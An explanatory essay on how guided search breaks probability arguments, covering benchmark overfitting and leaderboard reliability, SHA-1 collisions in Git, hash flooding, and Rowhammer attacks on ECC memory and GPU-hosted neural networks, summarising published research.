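Picking the best of many finished models is a fairly weak form of search, since the best of 1,000 equally good models scores only about 3.2 standard errors too high. A developer who uses each score to design the next model can inflate the score much more. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one set of data and measure it on a separate *test set*, or *holdout*. The score is a fair estimate if the test set had no influence on the model. Using earlier scores to design later models breaks this independence, even if nobody sees the test answers.

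*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list should score about 52.6 percent. But the contestant can also take the 500 or so lists that scored above 50 percent and submit their majority answer to each question. These lists beat chance by only about 0.6 percentage points on average, yet the majority vote combines their small advantages and should score about 61 percent. It would still score 50 percent on new questions. Each score shows whether a guess came slightly closer, like the faint click from the lock in the earlier example.

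For k submissions and n test questions, the error from picking the best random list is proportional to √(log k / n), while the error from the majority vote is proportional to √(k / n). Because the logarithm grows so slowly, a large test set stays reliable through a huge number of blind tries, but through far fewer guided ones.

This can happen without cheating. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 measurements of each. The measurements were random noise, and coin flips determined the labels to be predicted. The analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in training, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy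 could exceed 50 percent. The holdout accuracy was misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the measurements.

### Two repairs

The safest remedy is to collect new data for every check, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead proposed a program called Thresholdout, which controls what an analyst can learn from the holdout. The analyst can use the training data freely, but must send every question about the holdout, such as how accurate a classifier is, to the program. A longer paper by the same group, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives the procedure:

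1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times the program may reveal a disagreement between the two sets. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, calculate the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold, again with some random noise, return the training answer. The analyst already knew this number, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
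4. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with noise added, draw new noise for the threshold and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual record. An analyst who can learn very little about individual holdout examples cannot tailor a classifier to them. The holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on random data, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy close to 50 percent. When they made 20 of the 10,000 measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they added less noise than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover these experiments.

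Blum and Hardt's repair, the Ladder, is simpler and designed for competitions. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and calculates each submission's error rate on the hidden test set. If the error rate is lower than the previous best by more than one step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the previous best again, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

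An error rate can fall by one percentage point at most about 100 times, so the published record can change only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a contestant could receive, and therefore how many different models that feedback could lead them to submit. Blum and Hardt multiply the number of possible models across all these sequences by the chance that the test set misjudges a given one, which is the N × p bound again.

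The Ladder also weakens the majority-vote attack. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven set a new record on average, so the contestant has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 500. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the attack produced a large bias under the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, but only a small one under a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting for the Ladder to correct.

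### A second test set for ImageNet

Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to improve their scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many had tuned their models on the same test images. By the reasoning above, much of the apparent progress might have been false. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

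Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each percentage point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The accuracy of AlexNet, an influential early model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, while that of the best model on the old test fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

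If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because they had been tuned the most. Instead, they lost slightly less than older models. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the originals. The old scores therefore ranked the models well, even though they poorly predicted accuracy on slightly different photographs.

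Many people had worked on ImageNet for years, but their searching had apparently inflated test scores very little, partly because the test set was large. The best model's score had a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points, so even the best of a million equally good models would be expected to score only about one point too high. Blind selection could not have produced the 26-point gap between AlexNet and the best model. Feedback from test scores could in principle have done more, but Blum and Hardt suggested that it often does not because researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are, in effect, using the Ladder without knowing it.

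The result is less reassuring about who is in first place. The top model on the old test set came third on the new one, and the old fourth-place model came first. The two models' old scores differed by only 0.4 percentage points, small enough for modest selection or chance to affect which ranked higher.

### Current benchmarks

Recent tests of language models show a similar pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording benchmark questions changes models' scores but largely preserves their ranking, and concludes that benchmarks may overstate what the models can do.

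Small differences in rank mean even less than they did on ImageNet. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no selection. One of the three larger leads was no longer convincing if the company had privately tested as few as three versions. On a later edition of the leaderboard, Yang and Chen found a lead that remained convincing under every correction they tried.

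The reassuring ImageNet result does not apply when developers train on the test material itself. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, scored well on parts of a well-known benchmark after training on public test sets, without becoming generally more capable. Singh and colleagues tried something milder, training models on prompts and votes from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of this material in the training data from zero to 70 percent raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

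Modern benchmarks also tend to give more feedback than ImageNet did, because they report separate scores for many tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed that this can undermine the protection the Ladder provides. With a single overall score, a submission reveals information about the test set only when it sets a record. With separate scores for tasks such as mathematics, coding and safety, a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best under some weighting of the scores, so many more submissions reveal information. In the worst case, the test set needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is as large as it would need to be if the organiser answered every question directly.

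Allouah and Duchi tried an attack on four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They built thousands of systems that sent each question at random to one of two existing models, then combined these systems by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, and the final system came first on the test set but not on held-back questions in 49 percent of trials. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task, and the same thing happened in 95 percent of trials. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the rate rose from under 1 percent with the overall score to 99 percent with the task scores.

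These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same problem. They add that the commercial value of a high ranking gives companies a reason to exploit it.

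## Hash collisions in Git and in hash tables

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called the data's *hash*. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter normally gives a completely different one. Since there are more possible files than hashes, some files must share a hash. Two different pieces of data with the same hash are called a *collision*. Programmers rely on collisions being rare, and they almost never happen by accident, but people can produce them on purpose.

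Git, the program that most software projects use to record the history of their code, names everything it stores by its hash. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 and chose SHA-1, a function that produces 160-bit hashes. Each saved version of a project, or *commit*, contains the hash of the previous commit and links through other hashes to the project's files, so the latest commit's hash identifies the whole history. If a programmer saved a file with the same hash as an earlier one, Git would not store the new file and would return the earlier one in its place.

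### An accidental collision

In *Pro Git*, the manual on Git's website, Scott Chacon and Ben Straub write that an "organic" SHA-1 collision is less likely than every member of a programming team "being attacked and killed by wolves in unrelated incidents" on the same night.

A project with n stored objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of objects, and if hashes behave like random numbers, each pair collides with probability 1/2^160. The N × p bound applies again, with pairs as the tries. Ten million objects make about 5 × 10^13 pairs, and 2^160 is about 1.5 × 10^48, so the chance of any collision is about 3 in 10^35.

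Suppose, for illustration, that wolves kill ten people a year, chosen at random from 8 billion. One person's chance of dying this way on a given night is then about 3 in 10^12. For a team of three, the chance is about 4 in 10^35, almost the same as for the collision. For a team of four, it is more than 100 billion times smaller, so for all but the smallest teams the collision is more likely, contrary to the manual. The error is harmless, because nobody needs to prepare for either event. We can multiply the individual probabilities only because the manual specifies "unrelated incidents"; if one pack near the office could attack several team members, their deaths would not be independent.

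The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, so a 50 percent chance of a collision takes only about 2^80 objects, far fewer than the 2^160 possible hashes. To show how large 2^80 still is, Chacon and Straub imagine 6.5 billion people each adding the entire history of the Linux kernel, 6.5 million objects, to one project every second. They estimate that reaching 50 percent would take roughly two years, but the correct figure is about one year. An older edition on Git's website used 3.6 million objects for the kernel's history, for which two years was right.

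Chacon (2026) wrote in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that, as far as he knows, no Git project has ever had an accidental collision, which is consistent with the arithmetic. A reader of the news site LWN (2017) calculated that undetected memory errors are astronomically more likely than such a collision.

The current edition of the manual adds the word "organic" and, after the wolf comparison, a warning that people can deliberately create two files with the same hash. With these changes, Chacon and Straub limited their argument to the reference distribution for which it is true, where collisions happen only by chance.

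### Collisions made on purpose

In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, the result of an attack they called SHAttered. Google called the work "one of the largest computations ever completed" (quoted in LWN's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, 2017). Joey Hess, a programmer who raised the matter on Git's mailing list that day, wrote that the attack took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 100 years on one graphics processor.

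According to Git's *Upcoming breaking changes*, the attack took about 2^63 operations. A blind search, which hashes random files until two of them match, would take about 2^80, or 131,000 times as many. The researchers saved this work by exploiting SHA-1's structure, which processes a file in 64-byte blocks and updates an internal state after each one. They first found a pair of different blocks that left the two files' states almost equal, and then a second pair that removed the remaining difference. The first pair was useful progress even though it was not yet a collision, because the researchers could then search for the second pair separately.

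Once two files collide, anyone can append the same data to both and they will still collide. The compute-intensive search therefore had to succeed only once. Within days, people were offering a script and a website that produced new pairs of colliding PDFs with different pictures, according to Slashdot's *Apache Subversion Fails SHA-1 Collision Test, Exploit Moves Into The Wild*.

The first well-known project to be harmed was WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, although nobody had attacked it. WebKit kept its files and their history in a repository managed by Subversion, an older alternative to Git. Soon after the announcement, a developer added the two PDFs to the repository as part of a test of how the browser handled colliding files, and the repository stopped accepting changes. Subversion saved space by keeping only one copy of files with the same SHA-1 hash, but it also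 checked their contents with a second hash function, and those hashes did not match. The next day Narębski (2017), in *Re*, warned Git's developers that adding the two files breaks Subversion.

Before that week, the chance that a WebKit developer would add two colliding files was negligible. It became substantial once a colliding pair appeared online, because people copy and test interesting files. An argument from improbability can fail even for someone nobody is attacking, if somebody else has already searched for the improbable case and published it.

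SHAttered required both files to begin with the same data. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed this restriction in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* by producing a *chosen-prefix collision*, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then calculates endings that make the hashes equal. They used it to make two encryption keys with different people's names, and the same signature was valid for both. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors and cost about $75,000. They estimated that with cheaper rented machines, a chosen-prefix collision would cost $45,000 and a simpler one like SHAttered's would cost $11,000.

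Git's list of attacks gives 2^63 operations for this method and 2^68 for the best one published a year earlier. The computation needed for an attack had therefore fallen by a factor of about 30, while the chance of an accidental collision had not changed since 2005.

### Why Git was less exposed than it seemed

Torvalds doubted from the first day that the collision was a disaster for Git. In the discussion that Hess (2017) started with *SHA1 collisions found*, Torvalds pointed out that Git adds a short header giving the type and length of the data before hashing a file. Hess tested a colliding pair of PDFs of equal size, and Git gave them different hashes because the header had changed the hash function's internal state before it reached the colliding blocks. To produce a collision in Git, an attacker would have to repeat the large computation with the header included. Hess estimated that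 this would cost $75,000, while GitHub, the largest website for hosting Git projects, estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Torvalds also argued that the colliding files would be hard to use against source code. SHAttered cannot produce a match for a file somebody else has already written, so the attacker has to create both files, one innocent and one malicious, and persuade a project to accept the innocent one. Both must contain a stretch of random-looking data. A PDF can hide this data from readers, but programmers can see it in source code. David Lang, another participant, thought it would be hard to trick a maintainer into accepting a file full of binary data, and harder still to swap it afterwards. The attacker would also have to earn the project's trust first, and Torvalds noted that discovery would destroy that trust.

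Hess replied that a backdoor in the Linux kernel might be worth the money. He suggested hiding the random data in a commit message, after a character at which Git stops displaying the text, but withdrew the idea because both versions of the commit would still point to the same files. GitHub described a more serious attack on signed releases. A developer's signature covers the files in a release only through their hashes, so if an attacker replaced one file with a malicious file that had the same hash, the signature would still look valid. GitHub thought this would work best with binary files, such as images, in which people are unlikely to notice a small difference.

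Torvalds and Lang went through what an attacker would have to do and gave reasons why each step was difficult, rather than relying on the tiny chance of an accident. This is the right kind of argument when someone may be searching for a collision, but its conclusions can stop holding as attacks improve. The header is much less of an obstacle to a chosen-prefix collision, since the two files can begin with any headers the attacker likes. The attacker must still hide random-looking data and get a project to accept it.

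### Detecting collisions and replacing SHA-1

Torvalds's main reason for calm was that Git could easily detect the attack. Marc Stevens, whose research SHAttered was based on, and Dan Shumow of Microsoft had already written a program to detect it. The known attacks all rely on particular patterns of difference between two colliding files. While hashing a file, the program checks whether any block could belong to such a pattern. If so, it works out what the other file's block would be and tests whether the two blocks would collide. It therefore needs only one of the two files, and can reject the harmless one before any project accepts it.

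Within weeks of the announcement, GitHub began running this check on every SHA-1 hash it computed. Jeff King and Torvalds worked on adding the program to Git itself, as Git (2017) reported in its newsletter. Git's developers made it the default from version 2.13.0.

Collision detection slows Git down. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, measured how long one implementation of Git took to verify a copy of Git's own repository. Collision detection took about 7.5 of the 12.5 seconds. Reis then wrote a version that runs at 68 to 81 percent of the speed of plain SHA-1, compared with 28 to 29 percent for the existing one.

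A bigger limitation is that the program recognises only known methods of attack. Git's developers warn in their plan for replacing SHA-1 that future attacks may have no workable defence of this kind. In 2018 they chose SHA-256 as the replacement. Its hashes have 256 bits, and no one has published a way to find collisions much faster than a blind search, which would take about 2^128 operations. That is about 37 billion billion (2^65) times the work that SHAttered needed.

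The extra length is only part of the improvement. Torvalds observed that a hash's size is separate from how it is calculated, and that Git could use the first 160 bits of a better function. The probability of an accidental collision among ten million objects would still be 3 in 10^35, but finding one deliberately would take about 2^80 operations instead of 2^63.

Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since 2020, but people need to exchange work between old and new ones. In *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* (October 2025), Corbet reported that one developer, brian m. carlson, had done almost all of the work on SHA-256. By carlson's estimate, making the two kinds of repository work together would take 200 to 400 sets of changes, of which he had finished about 100. In *When should we release Git 3.0?* (2025), carlson recalled that the original plan had been to release Git 3.0 about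 a year later, with SHA-256 as the default for new repositories.

That did not happen. On December 2, 2026, Nesbitt (2026) reported in *This Week in Source Control* that a first preview of Git 2.98 was out and that, according to its release notes, 2.98 would be the third-from-last release before Git 3.0. At about four releases a year, version 3.0 should arrive in 2027. Git's developers have no plan to withdraw support for SHA-1, so existing projects can keep using it. According to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*, the timing depends on how quickly hosting websites support SHA-256.

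Chacon, who co-wrote the wolf comparison, thinks the switch is a mistake. He accepts that researchers have made collisions and that another would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but he believes that nobody has shown a practical way to exploit one in Git, and that the switch will take users everywhere a great deal of time. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, a Git developer, judged the practical threat similarly in 2022 but still supported the switch. He pointed out that the US standards agency NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, and that most users had probably started using Git since then.

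Chacon's assessment of the present danger is plausible, particularly with collision detection in place. The case for SHA-256 depends more on future danger. Replacing the hash function takes many years, and the cost of producing a collision has been falling, so a project that waited for a practical attack would have to rush the change while facing one.

### Hash tables

The same coincidence threatens the *hash table*, a much more common piece of software that programs use to look things up by name. A hash table has a row of numbered buckets. To store an entry, the program hashes the entry's name to get a bucket number and puts the entry there. To find it again, the program repeats the calculation and looks only in that bucket. If 1,000 names spread at random over 1,000 buckets, each bucket holds one on average, and a lookup takes only a step or two.

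Collisions are routine in a hash table because it has so few buckets, and a few collisions do no harm. But if nearly all the names land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new name there with all the earlier ones. Storing n names then takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 names.

The chance that 100 random names all fall into the same one of 1,000 buckets is 1 in 10^297. But someone who knows the hash function can try names one at a time and keep those that fall into the first bucket. About one name in 1,000 does, so collecting 100 takes about 100,000 tries, which a laptop can make in a fraction of a second. The search is this fast because each name can be tested separately, like the digits of a combination lock that clicks when each one is correct.

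In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach chose 90,000 short strings to collide in one version of the programming language Perl, which took nearly two hours to store them. Another version, with a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds, because the strings were unusual only in how the first version's function hashed them.

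They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intruders, by sending it carefully chosen packets at less than the speed of a typical dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was using all of its computer's processing time and dropping as much as 71 percent of the traffic it was supposed to inspect. Engineers call this *hash flooding*. Unlike ordinary flooding, it doesn't require enough bandwidth to overwhelm the target, because a small amount of data creates a large amount of work.

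Switching to SHA-256 would not solve the problem. A table with 1,000 buckets has to reduce every hash to one of 1,000 numbers, so about one name in 1,000 will land in any given bucket however good the function is. The search still takes little computation as long as the attacker can calculate where each name will go.

### Choosing the hash function at random

The solution, which predates the attack, is for a program to pick its hash function at random from a large family each time it runs. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman proposed this in *Universal Classes of Hash Functions* (1979). They called a family *universal* if, for every pair of different names, at most 1/m of its functions put both names into the same one of m buckets.

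One of their families works as follows. Treat each name as a whole number, and choose a prime number p larger than any of them. Pick a at random from 1 to p − 1, and b at random from 0 to p − 1. Then put the name x into the bucket numbered

((a × x + b) mod p) mod m,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The first step turns two different names into two different remainders below p, and each possible pair of different remainders arises from exactly one choice of a and b. All such pairs are therefore equally likely. For any given first remainder, at most (p − 1)/m of the other p − 1 remainders lead to the same bucket, so the chance of a collision is at most 1/m.

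This gives a guarantee about speed. When we look up one name in any set of n names, each of the other n − 1 shares its bucket with probability at most 1/m, so the expected number that do is at most (n − 1)/m. With as many buckets as names, that is less than one. The names need not be random, because the defender supplies the randomness by choosing a and b. The guarantee therefore covers even the worst set of names an attacker could devise, provided that the attacker chose it without information about a and b.

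For 100 names and 1,000 buckets, universality guarantees only that the chance of all the names landing in the same bucket is at most 1 in 1,000, because the first two would have to collide. For random names, the chance was 1 in 10^297. The weaker guarantee is more useful when someone may be choosing the names, because it still applies. The N × p bound also holds again, because an attacker who learns nothing about the secret choice can only guess.

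Attackers may learn something, however, if a program reveals the order of its table's entries or takes slightly longer to answer when two names share a bucket. With a function as simple as Carter and Wegman's, a few such clues can be enough to work out a and b. Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel Bernstein designed *SipHash* (2012) to prevent this. It mixes each name with a secret key of 128 random bits, and its results should look random to anyone without the key, even after they have seen many results for names they chose. The evidence for this is that cryptographers have tried and failed to break SipHash, but there is no proof, as there is for universality. Several programming languages, including Python, Ruby and Rust, adopted it for their hash tables.

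Adding a secret random number, or *seed*, to an ordinary hash function is not enough to prevent deliberate collisions. In 2012, Aumasson, Bernstein and Martin Boßlet showed that an attacker who did not know the seed could still attack MurmurHash, a popular fast hash function, by constructing names that collided for every seed.

The same mistake returned in 2025, more than twenty years after Crosby and Wallach's paper. Version 24 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, came with a new version of Google's JavaScript engine V8, whose developers had switched to a fast hash function called rapidhash. The switch brought back a problem that earlier versions had dealt with. In July, the Node.js project announced that attackers who controlled the names could generate many collisions without knowing the seed. It listed the flaw as CVE-2025-27209, rated it high severity and released a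 fix.

### Expensive searches and hidden information

Git's developers protect it by making collisions take too much computation to find, while the designers of hash tables hide a key that an attacker would need to search for them. Neither could use the other's solution. Two strangers who have the same file must get the same name for it, or Git could not compare their copies, so everyone has to know how to calculate the hash. A hash table's bucket numbers matter only inside one running program, so that program can keep its key secret. But there are so few buckets that anyone who had the key could find collisions with little computation.

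The two solutions also fail in different ways. SHA-256 is safe only while nobody finds a much faster way to search for collisions, and no experiment can rule that out. SHA-1 once seemed safe because nobody had found one. A secret key stops protecting a hash table if the key leaks, or if the hash function allows collisions that don't depend on the key, as happened with Node.js. A program can replace a leaked key when it restarts, but Git still hasn't changed its default hash function almost ten years after SHAttered.

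## Memory errors that happen by chance and memory errors that are caused

Hardware engineers also rely on some coincidences being too rare to matter. A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. Occasionally, a cosmic ray or electrical interference disturbs a charge enough to change a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. High-end servers therefore use *error-correcting (ECC) memory*, which commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. The code that sets the check bits ensures that any two valid 72-bit patterns differ in at least four places.

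If one bit flips, the pattern is one change away from the original and at least three away from any other valid pattern, so the hardware can repair it. If two bits flip, several valid patterns may be equally close, so the hardware reports an error and normally stops the program. If three bits flip, the nearest valid pattern may be a wrong one. In that case, the hardware changes a fourth bit, records a routine correction and passes on incorrect data.

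Engineers accept this weakness because three random flips in one word would be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping on a given day, independently of the others, and the computer repairs all single errors every night. A server with a billion words, or about 8 GB, will then have a flipped bit about once every two weeks. The chance that three particular bits flip on the same day is (10^−12)^3, or 10^−36. A 72-bit word contains 59,640 sets of three bits, so the N × p bound gives about 6 × 10^−32 per day for one word and 6 × 10^−23 per day for the whole server, or about one triple error every 5 × 10^19 years.

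Cubing the probability is valid only if the flips are independent, and they can be dependent even without an attacker. For example, a broken memory chip can corrupt many bits of the same word at once. Some servers use a stronger code called Chipkill, which keeps the system running even after an entire chip fails.

### Waiting for a random error

An attacker can exploit random memory errors without causing them. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes an attack on the software that runs Java programs. Before running an untrusted program, this software checks that the program cannot reach anything outside its own data. The check relies on memory keeping whatever the program writes there.

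Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passes the check and then fills the memory with about 105 million copies of a single address. If an error changes one copy, the altered address usually points to data of the wrong type. The program can use this mismatch to take control of the Java software.

An earlier study found that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, would compromise its security about 0.1 percent of the time. With Govindavajhala and Appel's program, a random error in the program's memory led to a takeover about 70 percent of the time. In another 3,032 trials, they flipped random bits anywhere in a computer's physical memory. The attack succeeded in 998 trials and something crashed in about 400, so an attacker who kept waiting would succeed before a crash about 71 percent of the time. A more cautious version of the program raised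 this to 94 percent.

The errors in both studies were random, but the 0.1 percent figure came from a program that did not arrange its memory to exploit them. An attacker can search for a harmful arrangement in advance and leave only the timing to chance. Govindavajhala and Appel could produce errors by heating the memory to 100°C instead of waiting for a cosmic ray.

ECC memory would protect against an attacker who waits for natural errors, because it would repair each flipped bit before the program could use it. Govindavajhala and Appel noted that cheap PCs usually lacked ECC memory.

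### Rowhammer

In 2014, researchers showed that software alone could cause memory errors through an effect called *Rowhammer*. DRAM stores bits in rows, and to read any bit, the chip must first open its row by raising the voltage on a wire. Opening a row repeatedly makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. The chip restores every cell's charge at least once every 64 milliseconds, but if a cell leaks too much before its charge is restored, its bit flips.

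*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports that repeated reads caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 reads could flip a bit, and a chip can open a row about every 50 nanoseconds, or more than a million times between refreshes. On one Intel computer, an ordinary program with no special privileges flipped more than 11,000 bits in a 2 GB module full of zeros. A similar program that read only one address flipped none, because the row stayed open.

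In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. If such cells were scattered independently, about one 72-bit word in 85,000 would contain at least three of them, and a module holding 2 GB of data would have about 3,000 such words. The same multiplication earlier gave one triple error in 5 × 10^19 years. The answer is so different because the calculation cubes the chance of a single flip, which has risen from one in a trillion to one in 1,700.

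### Finding three flips one at a time

Even so, many people expected ECC memory to stop Rowhammer from doing anything worse than crashing a computer. In the example above, words with exactly two susceptible cells outnumber words with three or more by about 70 to 1. An attacker who hammered blindly would almost certainly cause a double error first, and the hardware would detect it and stop the program. *ECCploit*, a summary by the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, gives "how unlikely is that!" as people's reaction to the idea of getting three flips without first getting two.

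In 2019, group members Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* that an attacker did not have to be so lucky. They discovered that reading a word takes measurably longer when the hardware has to correct an error in it. An attacker can therefore test for weak bits one at a time, using the delay to tell whether each one flipped. After finding three suitable bits in the same word, the attacker flips them together.

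The delay gives the attacker partial feedback, like the click of the combination lock. The attacker can test the 72 single bits in a 72-bit word instead of its 59,640 sets of three bits. ECC also makes the search safer for the attacker, because it repairs each single flip and keeps the computer running.

According to VUSec, finding usable flips could take from about half an hour to a week, depending on how clearly the attacker could observe the corrections. On one module, 0.06 percent of the row combinations the group considered would have caused silent errors. Cojocar and colleagues also found that ECC was still an obstacle because it greatly reduced the number of flips an attacker could use.

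Their experiments used DDR3 memory. *ECC.fail*, a 2025 paper, demonstrated an attack on Intel servers with the newer DDR4 memory. The error-correcting code on those servers was weaker than the three-flip argument requires, and two flips could often make the hardware "correct" a word to the wrong value.

### Random and chosen flips in neural networks

A neural network's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are stored in the same kind of memory. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and chosen errors in ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Its weights occupied about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 of them at random lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing.

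There are about 6 × 10^93 ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, too many to try. Rakin and colleagues used gradients, which also guide training, to estimate how much each flip would increase the network's errors. Their algorithm tries the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats the process on the damaged network. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers of weights, so 13 rounds take a few hundred trials. The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a small sample of images, but not the correct labels.

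The network's tolerance of random flips also depends on how its weights are stored. Rakin and colleagues used *quantized* weights, which are whole numbers within a fixed range, so no single flip can make a weight enormous. Many networks instead use floating-point weights, in which some bits form an exponent that sets the number's size. In the researchers' simulations, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could ruin the network.

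If each weight has 32 bits, a random flip has a one-in-32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. The chance that at least one of 100 random flips does so is 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96 percent. The claim that random errors are harmless fails here even if nobody searches for damaging bits, because it was carried over from a different number format.

### Error correction on graphics cards

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer errors on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. With ECC switched off, they found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested. But the five image classifiers they attacked used floating-point weights, and a single flip in an exponent was enough to lower each one's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points.

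In July 2025, NVIDIA responded with a security notice that pointed to the researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). That was a reasonable conclusion about the attack the researchers had demonstrated. ECC on these cards protects memory in chunks of 16 bytes. If 16 bit flips per gigabyte fell independently, the chance that any chunk on the 48 GB card contained two of them would be about one in 10,000.

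Other researchers soon found more flips on the same model of card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of these attacks alongside its own. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that flips are independent.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Expected chunks per GB with two flips |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach | 45 | 0.000015 |
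| GDDRHammer | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 98 |

The expected number of double errors grows with the square of the flip rate. GPUThor flips about 7,000 times as many bits as GPUHammer, so it should cause about 50 million times as many double errors. Memory chips have defenses meant to detect hammering, and earlier attacks diverted them by opening decoy rows about as often as the damaging rows. GPUThor's main improvement was to open the damaging rows much more often than the decoys.

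The researchers hammered half a gigabyte of the A6000's memory with ECC off. If flips were independent, about 49 chunks would have two flips, and they found 53, so multiplying the probabilities was nearly correct. The mistake was to assume that the rate of single flips would stay as low as it was in the first attack. On another card, the A5000, they found 306 double errors and two triple errors.

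With ECC on, the A6000 detected 94 double errors, about one per hour of hammering, and wrongly "corrected" one triple error. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, but programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detection. The reassuring argument about ECC depended on detection stopping the attack.

Lin and colleagues used this delay to take over the computer that contained the card. They again located the flips separately, which took about four days, using traces that the corrections left. The final attack took less than two minutes. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were suitable, but they worked only on computers that did not restrict the card's access to main memory. The triple error worked even on a computer with that restriction.

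NVIDIA published new advice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for scientists, summarised the advice for administrators, who should leave ECC on, restrict the card's access to main memory and monitor errors, but not treat ECC as a complete defence. GPUThor caused no flips in the newer cards that the researchers tested, or in those with HBM, the kind of memory in many data-centre GPUs. This is some reassurance about those cards, but the A6000 also looked fairly safe until someone found a more effective way to hammer it.

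### Where improbability still protects memory

*Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) explains that memory chips become more vulnerable as their cells get smaller and closer together. The GPUHammer paper cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 4,800 in a later type of mobile memory. *Retrospective* (2023), which looks back on the 2014 discovery, reports that the industry has responded by changing its chips, memory standards and memory controllers. Many chips now track which rows open often and refresh the neighbouring rows, but they can track only a limited number of rows, which is why attackers use decoys.

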